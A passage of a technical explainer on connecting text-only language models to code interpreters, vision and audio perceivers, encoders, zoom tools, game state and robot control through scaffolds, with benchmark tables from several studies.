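In each of these cases, someone or something had to see that a program would help and describe the problem to it. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the original Qwen3-30B-Thinking did neither well. The task was to count arrangements, treating two as the same if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. The model reasoned in text and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which cannot be right because a count must be a whole number.

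The model then called the interpreter for the first time. It copied its faulty assumptions about reflections into the code, and the program rounded the result down to 75. The correct answer was 88. The interpreter did the division correctly, but rounding removed the fraction, which was the only visible sign of the error. After training, the model used the interpreter throughout, checked intermediate results, and reached 88.

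Calling a tool sooner or more often is not enough to improve accuracy. In a further experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded their model for using code early. Its first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 did not measurably change.

A model can also learn to write tool calls without learning what they are for. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 4B model only on solutions that used Python, its accuracy with the tool off fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It kept writing programs even though it had no interpreter to run them, made up the output, and reasoned from the invented numbers until it ran out of tokens.

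## Can a text-only model be given sight, hearing or another sense?

A code interpreter and a language model both work with text, so a scaffold can pass a program between them unchanged. A photograph or sound recording first has to go through another network trained on images or sound. That network might send the text model a caption, answers to questions the text model asks, scores for the text model's guesses, or a list of numbers that represents the signal. These approaches differ in how much the text model can do with what it receives and how much of the work the other network has already done.

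### What a model learns about sights and sounds from text

Text contains a lot of information about how things look and sound, and some of it ends up in a model's weights. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) prompted text-only models to "see" or "hear". The prompts brought the models' internal representations closer to those of networks trained on images or sound. This means, roughly, that things with similar representations in one network were more likely to have similar representations in the other.

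A prompt of this kind can bring out a hidden capability, but it can't give the model the reading on a particular gauge. What models learn from text also has gaps. *AuditoryBench++* (2025), a test of what language models know about sounds without hearing them, reports scores close to random guessing on comparison questions.

Verma and Pilanci (2025), in *Large Language Models Implicitly Learn to See and Hear Just By Reading*, fed pieces of images and audio into a network that started from weights trained on text. They report that those weights helped it classify images and sounds, so some of the processing a network learns from text may be useful for other signals. But they changed what the network takes as input, which a scaffold that can only send text cannot do.

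### Captions and vision tools

The simplest way to connect a text model to a picture is to describe the picture in its prompt. Zeng, Attarian and colleagues (2022), in *Socratic Models*, did this with GPT-3, an early large language model, and a vision model of the same kind as CLIP. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions. It can score how well a piece of text matches a picture, but it can't write text. Their scaffold produces a caption in three steps:

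1. The vision model compares the picture with long lists of places and objects, and with phrases such as "are two people". The scaffold keeps the best matches.
2. The scaffold inserts these labels into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes 20 possible captions.
3. The vision model scores the captions against the picture, and the scaffold returns the best one.

All the training on images is in the vision model. GPT-3 contributes general knowledge about which things go together and how people write captions.

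Zeng and colleagues tested the scaffold on 100 pictures from COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written by people. One of their measures, CIDEr, compares a caption with the human ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The scaffold scored 44.5, while ClipCap, which was trained on COCO's own pictures and captions, scored 152.4. When the prompt also contained three captions from COCO, the scaffold's score rose to 76.3. Those captions were about other pictures, so part of the gap must have been due to style. For a photograph of a table by a window, ClipCap wrote "A wooden table sitting in front of a window", while the scaffold described "an inviting dining space with plenty of natural light". The scaffold also missed details such as the colour of a shirt or the expression on a face, because the vision model's output didn't include them.

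A second test used pictures from articles, and GPT-3 received each article's text along with the labels. The scaffold scored 38.9, well above the 11.3 of an earlier system trained for the task. However, Zeng and colleagues found that a language model could do about as well from the article alone, so the labels seem to have contributed little. The score rose to 93.8 when GPT-3 also received a person's description of the picture, so it could evidently use much better information than the vision model was providing.

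The same approach works with sound. In one example, a vision model identifies what a video shows, and GPT-3 suggests sounds that might go with it. An audio model then picks the suggestion that best matches the video's audio. GPT-3 uses that sound to propose what the person in the video is doing, and the vision model ranks the proposals.

Zeng and colleagues fixed the order of the steps in advance. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MM-REACT*, let the text model decide which tool to use. They connected ChatGPT, which at the time accepted only text, to a set of Microsoft's vision programs. These included programs for writing captions, locating objects, and reading printed text and receipts. The system runs the agent loop from the first section, with the vision programs as its tools:

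1. When a user uploads a picture, the scaffold gives ChatGPT only the name and location of the file.
2. If ChatGPT needs to know something about the picture, it writes a request that begins with the word "Assistant" and includes the file's location.
3. The scaffold searches ChatGPT's output for that word, works out which program to run, and runs it on the file.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the prompt as text. For a located object, this is its name and the coordinates of two corners of a box around it.

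In one demonstration, the system read several receipts and added up the cost of a trip. In another, it got a physics question wrong when it used ChatGPT and right when it used a text-only version of GPT-4, which suggests that the error was in the reasoning. Yang and colleagues give examples rather than accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how often the system worked. They acknowledge that it fails if it lacks the right vision program. All the programs' descriptions also had to fit into ChatGPT's context window, which then held 4,096 tokens.

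### A conversation with a perceiver

Huang and colleagues replaced the collection of specialised tools with one general perceiver, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can answer follow-up questions from the text model, DeepSeek-R1. At the start, only the perceiver receives the picture and the question. It describes both to the text model, and the two models then exchange messages.

Besides MathVista and MathVision, they used MMMU, a set of college-level questions in many subjects, with pictures, and MMMU Pro, a harder version that has more answer options and leaves out questions that models could answer from the text. The table includes GPT-4o both with its own image input and as a text-only model.

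| Accuracy (%) | MMMU | MMMU Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, words only | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, before fine-tuning | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with perceiver | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, words only | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o, words only, with perceiver | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with its own image input | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

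DeepSeek-R1 with its perceiver outscored GPT-4o with images on three of the four tests, but two of these wins are weak evidence that the collaboration helped. On MathVista, the small perceiver alone scored within a point of GPT-4o, and on MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o without seeing any images. MMMU Pro was the only test where the pair beat GPT-4o and neither model could do so alone, and the margin was half a point. GPT-4o stayed slightly ahead on MMMU, but DeepSeek-R1 overtook it there with a score of 69.7% when InternVL3-8B was the perceiver.

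More impressively, the pair scored 20.4 points higher on MMMU Pro than DeepSeek-R1 alone and 17.4 points higher than the original perceiver alone. A question about a botanical drawing shows how a pair can outperform both of its parts. On its own, the perceiver identified long, narrow leaves and chose the grass family. When paired with text-only GPT-4o, it described the same leaves and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. GPT-4o correctly inferred from this that the plant was more likely a sedge.

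Huang and colleagues also tried medical questions from the same two collections. For these, the perceiver was Lingshu-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B specialised for medical images.

| Accuracy (%) | MMMU, medical | MMMU Pro, medical |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, words only | 56.0 | 36.0 |
| Lingshu-7B alone | 65.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with Lingshu-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o with its own image input | 78.0 | 59.1 |

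GPT-4o scored highest on both, but the pair was close behind. The second column is probably the best evidence that the models achieved something together. A perfect referee who picked the correct answer whenever either model gave it alone would score about 58% if the models' successes were independent, and less if they tended to succeed on the same questions, as seems likely. The pair scored slightly more than 58% without a referee, so the conversation probably led to some correct answers that neither model would have given alone.

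### Where the score comes from

Part of every score in these tables does not depend on sight. Without pictures, DeepSeek-R1 answered more than a third of the MMMU Pro questions correctly, even though the designers had tried to remove questions that need no picture. Lucky guesses and clues in the wording presumably explain these answers. The gain of 20.4 points is therefore a better measure of what the perceiver added than the final score of 57.2%. Some newer tests reduce this problem. *MM-CoT* (2025), a test of reasoning about pictures and videos, uses wrong options that are hard to rule out from the text alone. It reports that accuracy on the medium and hard video questions drops by 30% to 70% when models don't receive the video.

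The perceiver's large share of the MathVista score is even clearer when GPT-4o is the text model. Before any fine-tuning, the perceiver, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 65.1% on MathVista both alone and when paired with text-only GPT-4o. That is 34 points higher than GPT-4o scored without the perceiver.

GPT-4o contributed to the perceiver's skill by generating its training conversations. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions about computer-generated charts and diagrams, then play both the perceiver and the text model in up to eight conversations per question. They kept the conversations that led to the answer GPT-4o gave when it was given the picture directly.

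Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with text-only GPT-4o and a perceiver that hadn't received this training. The untrained perceiver still produced 88% of the gain on MMMU, 96% on MMMU Pro and 91% on MathVista, but only 45% of the small gain on MathVision. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on training from a stronger image model. The follow-up questions mattered even less, as scores fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points when the perceiver could give only one description.

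Because the perceiver writes the final answer, it is harder to tell which model solved a question. The perceiver could answer without using the conversation, or change a correct answer reached there. But on MathVision it did so much better with DeepSeek-R1 than alone that it must often have used DeepSeek-R1's conclusions.

Huang and colleagues also left out of the training data any question that GPT-4o could answer without the picture, and any for which none of the eight conversations reached the right answer. They explain that the pictures in the second group were usually too complex or abstract to describe well in words. This filter didn't affect the test questions, so it didn't raise the scores directly. But the second group means that GPT-4o could answer some questions when given the picture that it couldn't answer through conversation, even when it played both parts.

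The errors on MMMU Pro suggest the same thing. Huang and colleagues compared the perceiver alone, GPT-4o with its own image input, and text-only GPT-4o with the perceiver. On more than half of the questions, all three were right or all three were wrong. The next largest group contained questions that the perceiver got wrong alone but the other two got right, so the collaboration helped. The third largest contained questions that GPT-4o could answer with the picture but not through the perceiver, often because the perceiver had misread or miscommunicated something.

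### Guessing until a scorer approves

A perceiver has to be able to write. Ashutosh, Gandelsman and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can see and hear without any training*, use a helper that only gives scores. Their method, MILS, captions a picture as follows:

1. A text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes about 30,000 possible captions without any information about the picture.
2. A scoring model similar to CLIP turns the picture into a list of numbers, **a**, and each caption into another list, **b**. The score is the cosine similarity, **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖), which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction.
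3. The scaffold puts the 50 best captions into a prompt, and Llama writes new ones based on them.
4. The cycle repeats until the best captions stop changing much or the scaffold reaches a set number of rounds.

If captions that mention beaches and surfboards score well, Llama writes more like them, and the details gradually become more specific. Llama's only information about the picture is which of its own captions scored well.

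The same text model can caption sounds if the scaffold uses a different scorer. According to *Text-Only LLM Goes Multimodal*, a summary of the work, MILS uses SigLIP for pictures, ViCLIP for video and ImageBind for audio. The summary also reports scores on METEOR, which measures similarity to human captions and allows for synonyms. MILS scored 12.4 on a set of audio clips, compared with 9.4 for an earlier method, ZerAuCap. On video, it scored 14.4, compared with 11.3 for a model trained to caption videos.

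The title's "without any training" is true in the sense that nobody trained the text model or the system as a whole further for the task. But the scorers had learned to match text with pictures, video or sound before anyone attached them to Llama. They do the job of the verifiers discussed earlier and have the same limitation. A scorer can only choose among the captions the text model proposes. If it can't distinguish a needle at 40 from a needle at 60, more guesses will not help.

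*Zero-Shot, But at What Cost?* (Benhammou, Trautmann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the picture test on 5,000 COCO photographs. It compared MILS with two systems that write a caption in one pass, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that takes images) and BLIP-2 (an open system described below).

| | MILS | GPT-4V | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 32.3 | 59.2 | 85.7 |
| Running time | 116 h 40 min | 6 h 48 min | 32 min |
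| Cost | $291.66 | $5.41 | $0.65 |

MILS cost about 450 times as much as BLIP-2 and scored much lower. The score may understate the quality of its captions, because they aren't written in COCO's style. For one photograph, MILS wrote "Individual in a wetsuit on the shore with a board", which is a reasonable description in unusual words. But GPT-4V's captions weren't in COCO's style either, and they scored nearly twice as high.

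It also isn't clear that so much guessing improved on the older approach. The scaffold of Zeng and colleagues, which gave GPT-3 some labels and asked for only 20 captions, scored 44.5 on CIDEr and 15.0 on METEOR. MILS also scored 15.0 on METEOR. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples of COCO and different models, GPT-3 and Llama. Still, it suggests that giving the model a few words about the picture can make thousands of guesses unnecessary.

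### Numbers from an encoder

Labels, descriptions and scores all leave out most of what the vision or audio model has computed. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?*, tried to pass on that internal information directly. An encoder is a network that turns signals into lists of numbers, like the embeddings used in retrieval. Most of their experiments used Uni-Mol, an encoder trained on molecules, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the text model. In the version that needs only text, the scaffold does the following:

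1. Uni-Mol turns each molecule into a long list of numbers.
2. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, shortens the list to 20 numbers while keeping as much of the variation between molecules as possible.
3. The scaffold writes the numbers into the prompt for 20 example molecules, each with a measured property, such as how well it dissolves in water.
4. It adds the numbers for a new molecule, and Llama predicts the property.

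In another version, the encoder's list goes directly into the network in place of one token. Multiplying the list by a random matrix first gives it the right length and roughly preserves the angles between lists, so similar molecules still have similar lists. A simple calculation then shifts and scales the numbers to bring their average and spread closer to those of real tokens. This takes about two seconds and requires no training, but it does require access to the text model's internals.

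Molecules make a useful test because chemists can already write them as text. In SMILES notation, for example, ethanol is CCO. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare the encoder's numbers with ordinary text and with random noise in place of a token. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Property | SMILES text | 20 numbers as text | Adjusted list in place of a token | Random noise |
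|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility (ESOL) | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Solubility (AqSolDB) | 1.92 | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.95 |
| Passage through gut cells | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Toxicity | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.50 |

Both versions beat random noise on all five properties, so Llama got some information from an encoder it had never been trained to read. But SMILES text was better in all but one case. These figures are averages of the best three of ten runs, which makes every method look more dependable than it is.

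The results are harder to interpret when the prompt contains both the SMILES text and the encoder's list. On ESOL, adding the adjusted list raised the correlation between predicted and true values from 0.465 to 0.542, but adding random noise raised it to 0.540. Noise improved results on all five properties at least slightly, so the gain can't be credited to what Uni-Mol had learned about molecules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra item works like a pause, giving the network more computation before it answers. They also found that most of the model's attention went to the SMILES text.

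A separate test used multiple-choice questions about molecules and a smaller Llama model with 8 billion weights. The model's average accuracy was 28.9% with SMILES text and 38.4% with the encoder's lists instead. MolT5, a model trained specifically on molecules, scored 55.4%. The improvement was largest on questions about structure, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 51.3%. One would expect this if the lists carried real information about the molecules, though Zhang and colleagues report no results with random noise for this test.

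Zhang and colleagues also tried pictures and sounds, which have no equivalent of SMILES. The text model had to use labelled examples to assign each new item to one of 50 classes. Its accuracy was 17.2% on photographs from ImageNet and 18.2% on sounds from videos in VGGSound. They put random guessing at 2%, but they report "top-3" accuracy, and if that means the model had three guesses per item, chance would be 6%. Both results are above chance either way, but far too low to be useful. The encoders had also done the hardest part by giving similar lists to similar pictures, so the text model only had to match each new list to the labelled examples it resembled.

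### Models trained on images

BLIP-2 also sends a language model numbers from an image encoder, but its developers trained a small network between the two. This network, called the Query Transformer, turns the encoder's output into something the language model can use. The encoder and the language model keep their original weights. The survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) describes a similar arrangement in Flamingo, where new layers connect a fixed image encoder to a fixed language model.

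These systems are hard to classify as either added scaffolds or newly trained models. BLIP-2 leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so its trained connector could count as a perceiver that sends soft prompts instead of sentences. Its captions show that a language model trained only on text can make good use of visual information once another component is trained to present it. The weak results with untrained connections are therefore probably due more to the translation than to the text model. But training a connector isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues trained some small connectors on descriptions of molecules, and all of them predicted solubility less accurately than the untrained method, apparently because there was too little suitable data.

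The fairest comparison between an added sense and a built-in one comes from GPT-4o, because Huang and colleagues tested it with each. The perceiver gave text-only GPT-4o about 81% of the improvement that its own image input provides on MMMU, 75% on MMMU Pro, 53% on MathVision and slightly more than 100% on MathVista. A perceiver with 7 billion weights could therefore provide most of the benefit of GPT-4o's own vision on these tests. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the result might be different for models with better vision.

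Image-trained models can reason less well when a problem is presented as a picture instead of text, which may partly explain why text-only models do so well with a perceiver. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) tested image-trained models on text-only reasoning problems, shown either as text or as pictures of the text. The models did markedly worse with the pictures, even though they could read the words in them accurately. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) also found a drop, and links it mainly to shorter chains of reasoning. A perceiver partly avoids this problem because the model that does the reasoning receives only text.

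According to *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026), pairing a language model with a separate image model, one of the field's early methods, adds delay and can't fully capture how looking and thinking alternate. More recent methods try to separate looking from thinking inside a single model. Pairing still has a practical advantage when a strong text model has no image-trained version, because only the small image model needs training and either model can be replaced later.

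An experimenter can separate errors of sight from errors of reasoning by replacing the perceiver with a person. *Lost in Perception* (2026) includes a condition in which the model attempts physics and geometry problems with a human-written caption instead of the picture. If a text model fails with an accurate and complete caption, a better perceiver is unlikely to help. Huang and colleagues suggest that a comparison with a version of DeepSeek-R1 fully trained on images would also be informative, but building one was beyond the scope of their study.

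## What is lost when a scaffold turns perception into words?

When a text-only model works through a perceiver, it learns about a scene only from what the perceiver writes. Information theory limits what such a system can find out. Let S be the scene, D the description and R the text model's response. If the model has no other access to the scene, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This rule, called the data-processing inequality, means that the model can't have more information about the scene than the description contains. If the description mentions a kettle on a hob, the model may still guess that the kettle is metal, but it would make the same guess about every scene with that description.

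For some questions the limit hardly matters. Each of the 64 squares on a chessboard is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which makes 13 possible states, so a position takes at most

64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits

A line of 64 characters can record which piece, if any, is on each square of a chessboard, and a few more characters can record whose turn it is and which special moves are still legal. A photograph of the board takes up millions of bits, but the additional information is about the wood, the lighting and the table, so a model choosing a move loses nothing by reading the line of text instead.

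A drawing of two circles that nearly touch is harder to put into words. A typical description would be "two blue circles side by side", and no reasoning can recover the width of the gap from that. Words could convey the width if they gave coordinates. On a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000 points, a straight line needs four coordinates of about ten bits each, so six lines take about as many bits as a chess position. But people rarely describe drawings by their coordinates, whereas chess has a standard notation that covers everything a player needs. The perceiver would also have to measure the coordinates accurately.

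Follow-up questions loosen the limit because they let the text model select the information it gets. Suppose a question about a picture depends on one of 100 details, all equally likely, and the description mentions 20 of them. The description then includes the needed detail a fifth of the time. If the text model can identify which detail it needs, a follow-up question gets it every time, provided the perceiver answers correctly. The inequality still holds, but D is now the whole conversation.

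Follow-up questions help only if they cover what the description left out. Suppose the needle on a pressure gauge is bent, but the perceiver reports only "the needle points to 40" because nothing indicates that the bend matters. Someone looking at the photograph would probably notice the bend, but the text model has no sign of it and may ask about the units and never about the needle's shape. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, follow-up questions added less than two points, perhaps partly for this reason. Their perceiver also received the original question at the start, so its first description could already include much of what the text model needed.

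### Speech and transcripts

The usual way to connect a text model to speech is to run a speech recogniser first and put the transcript in the prompt. The transcript keeps the words but drops tone, stress and usually the speaker's identity. "I didn't say he took it" can mean several things depending on which word the speaker stresses. The alternative is a model trained on audio, which receives the sound itself.

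Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, uses mutual information to predict when the two approaches should differ. If A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, the transcript loses

I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

This difference should be close to zero for a question about facts, but it may be large for a question about the speaker's mood. Billa compared four audio models with pipelines that used Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. The table shows one of these pipelines.

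| Accuracy (%) | Whisper, then Qwen2.5-7B | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Positive or negative | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common sense | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| Emotion | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

The first three tasks depend on the words, and the pipeline did about as well as the best audio model. The last two use dialogue from television, where tone should help, yet the pipeline still beat or nearly matched the three smaller audio models. Only Gemini clearly beat the pipeline, and only on sarcasm. Billa compared Gemini only with pipelines built on other language models, so Gemini's eight-point lead may come from hearing the tone or from reasoning better about the words.

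Billa also paired Whisper with the language model inside each of the smaller audio models. When Ultravox and its matching pipeline both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa then erased the part of the audio models' internal activity that predicts the text, and accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Erasing a random part of the same size lowered accuracy on news topics by only four to seven points. Erasing pitch and loudness from Ultravox lowered its accuracy on emotion and sarcasm by only three or four points.

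Ultravox therefore received information that a transcript leaves out and kept some of it through its last layers, but made little use of it. The data-processing inequality gives only an upper limit, and a model can fall far short of it. However, these models are fairly small or old, and newer ones may use tone better.

The evidence on background noise is mixed. With other voices as loud as the speaker, Billa's main pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the three tasks that depend on words, while the audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. But *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports that an audio model did better than a pipeline with a similar language model on noisy Korean questions, where one wrong character can change the question.

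*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. In one, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the language model working from the transcript chose the wrong action. The audio model could often recover the intended command in such cases. In another example, the audio model changed "rap" to "rock", while the pipeline transcribed the word correctly and kept it. Which approach is better in noise probably depends on how well the recogniser handles the language and how much a single word matters.

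A scaffold can restore some of the lost information by passing on several candidate transcripts instead of one, or by running other programs that label the speaker and the emotion. But each label covers only a feature that somebody thought of in advance.

### Seeing the picture and still missing the answer

Models that take in images directly don't need them described in words, but they can still miss simple details. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude on tasks with simple drawings that people find trivial. These included counting how often two lines cross, deciding whether two circles touch or overlap, naming the circled letter in a word, and following coloured paths on a simple subway map.

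The four models averaged 58% over all seven tasks, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. The four averaged 57% on crossing lines, where guessing gives 33%, and 87% on the pairs of circles, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy on some tasks rose to nearly 100% when the shapes were further apart. These models date from 2024, so the scores don't describe current ones. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026).

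Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also looked for the point where the information was lost. In two small open models, they trained a very simple classifier on the image encoder's output. The classifier solved the line and circle tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, even when it used that output in the form the language model receives. The information had reached the language model, which failed to turn it into the right words. This failure differs from that of a text-only model given a vague caption, and a more detailed picture may not fix it.

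### Zooming, cropping and drawing

Many scaffolds let a model crop part of a picture and enlarge it. This often corrects a wrong answer, for two possible reasons. Models usually receive a shrunken copy of a large picture, so a crop from the original may contain new detail. The enlarged region also takes up more tokens, which may make the same detail easier for the model to use.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the two in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights:

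1. The model received a copy with about one-seventeenth of the original pixels and answered wrongly.
2. The experimenters added a sharp crop of the relevant region from the original. If the model now answered correctly, and a crop of a random region did not have this effect, they counted the error as one that zooming fixes.
3. They then replaced the sharp crop with a blurry one, which they had cut from the shrunken copy and enlarged.

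By the data-processing inequality, the blurry crop can't contain anything not already in the shrunken copy. It still fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, depending on the model and the test. When Ge and colleagues allowed any degree of enlargement, between 68% and 94% of the errors could be fixed without new image information. Most of the time, zooming brought out an ability the model already had, and for the remaining errors it supplied information the model had never received.

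On V*, a test of small details in large pictures, accuracy rose from 48–59% to 91–95%. But the experimenters supplied the correct region from the test's annotations, whereas an ordinary scaffold has to find it.

Finding the region seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained two copies of the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 records of tool use. After each tool request, one copy received the resulting image, such as a crop, and the other received only a note that the output had been skipped. The copy that received only the note did slightly better, averaging 71.2% over six tests compared with 69.8%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the gain from such tools comes mainly from writing down where to look and what to look for.

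Their own results suggest more simply that the tools produced no gain to explain. The original model, answering directly without tools or extra training, averaged 73.9% on the same six tests, and neither trained copy beat it. Shao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which only 57% of the crops contained the relevant object. A crop of the wrong place can't help much, so their result is compatible with the large gains Ge and colleagues measured with correct crops.

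Other work does support their broader claim. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), several recent studies found that most of the improvement from training models to use visual tools comes from the models themselves rather than from the returned pictures. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) trains the benefit of zooming into the weights. Its models answer in a single pass and outscore agents that zoom while they work on tests of fine detail.

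Other tools add something to the picture. In *Visual Sketchpad* (2024), a model writes a program that draws on the image, then views the result before choosing its next step. For crossing lines, such a program might mark each place where the two colours meet, so that the model only has to count the marks. But if the program finds the crossings itself, it does the perception for the model, much as a code interpreter does the arithmetic in a calculation. A simpler aid is to print grid lines and coordinates over the picture, as *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) does with game screens.

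### Playing from the screen or from the program

In a computer game, a scaffold can often do without vision, because the game's program keeps an exact record of where everything is and the scaffold can copy that record into the prompt.

*Voyager* (2023), an early agent for the building game Minecraft, works this way. The scaffold gives the language model a text description of nearby blocks and the player's inventory. The model proposes a task and writes a program for it, which controls the player through Mineflayer, a set of ready-made commands. The scaffold runs the program, returns any errors and has the model check whether the task succeeded. Programs that work are saved in a library for later use. Voyager discovered many more items and skills than earlier agents, but it did so without seeing the screen or pressing keys. A later extension, *VoyagerVision* (2025), added images.

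*lmgame-Bench* (2025) measures how much a scaffold contributes by switching it on and off. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the perception module reads the board from the game program and lists entries such as "Box at (2,3)". A memory module records recent moves and adds lessons written by o3, a strong reasoning model. The other game in the table is 2048, in which players slide numbered tiles together.

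| Average score | No modules | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sokoban | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o, Sokoban | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| o4-mini, 2048 | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |

A short list can describe a Sokoban board completely, as it can a chess position. When given that list, o4-mini and Gemini scored several times higher, so they could already plan but had been misreading the screen. GPT-4o scored zero even with a perfect description, so it evidently also lacked the planning ability that Sokoban requires, and these modules did not supply it.

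The large gains in 2048 are less impressive when compared with random play, which scored 100.4. Memory raised GPT-4o from well below that score to slightly above it, perhaps because the record of recent moves stopped it from repeating moves that did nothing. Two other weak models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also rose from far below the random score to about the same level.

Super Mario Bros. has no such simple list, so o3 describes the screen. *lmgame-Bench* found that this helped less. GPT-4o's average distance doubled from 1,028 to 2,047, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 1,540 to 1,268, and scores varied widely between runs. o3's description can include its judgement about what matters on the screen, so any improvement may not come from better perception alone.

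### How much of a robot's control do people write?

The same question arises for actions. A scaffold can give the model controlling a robot one command that stacks a set of blocks, or separate commands for finding an object, working out joint angles and closing the gripper. With the single stacking command, the programmer has already solved most of the problem.

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied how much help models received in controlling a simulated robot. Twelve models wrote programs for the robot to carry out seven tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill or passing an object from one arm to the other. At the easiest level, the models had high-level commands and exact object positions from the simulator. The next level replaced the exact positions with estimates from camera images. The third offered only low-level commands with examples of how to use them, and the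 fourth removed the examples.

Average success fell at each step. People who wrote programs with the same low-level commands, and could debug them beforehand, succeeded 88.5% of the time, which no model matched with a single program. The low-level commands still included a trained network for finding objects and a solver for the arm's movements, so success at this level doesn't mean that a language model can control motors directly. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a newer set of 25 robot tasks, leaves out specialist vision programs, exact positions and ready-made task programs.

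Fu and colleagues then let the models revise their programs using feedback from each attempt. Text output and error messages helped. Adding camera images to that text made the results worse, even for models that accept images. When a separate image model instead described the scene and what had changed since the last attempt, the results were better than with the text output alone.

A description can't contain more information than the images it comes from, but this result shows that this limit doesn't always predict performance well. Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining code-writing with images of physical work because their training rarely includes the two together. The describing model also received the task instructions and judged whether the robot had finished, so it did more than translate pictures into words.

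The agent combined these descriptions with a library of nine helper functions and several parallel attempts at each program. It used only low-level commands, yet it equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison favours the agent because it could try again after a failure, while each human program ran once, and because its helper functions came from models' successful programs for the same seven tasks.

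Trying again can also bring in new information. In one task, a mobile robot had to pick up a radio but often lost sight of it by getting too close. The agent moved the robot to get a better view and succeeded in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for the human-written program. A robot can gather information by moving its camera, just as a text model can by asking follow-up questions.

The main alternative is to train a model to go directly from camera images and instructions to movements. Fu and colleagues compared their agent, a scaffolded language model, with one such model, π0.5, on 30 tasks, and neither was reliable. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 succeeded about 25% of the time and the agent about 20%. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, the agent did much better, succeeding 16% of the time compared with less than 1% for π0.5.

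### When the world doesn't wait

Descriptions, follow-up questions and repeated attempts all take time. In a chess problem the delay only costs money, but a driver or a player of an action game may have to act before the conversation is over.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a scaffold makes k calls of t seconds each, and the situation changes at random, on average once every τ seconds. The chance that it hasn't changed by the time the system acts is

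e^(−kt/τ)

If each call takes two seconds and the situation changes every ten seconds on average, the chance that it has not changed is 82% after one call and 14% after ten. If the system decides correctly 60% of the time with one call and 95% with ten, its decision is both correct and in time about 49% of the time with one call and 13% with ten.

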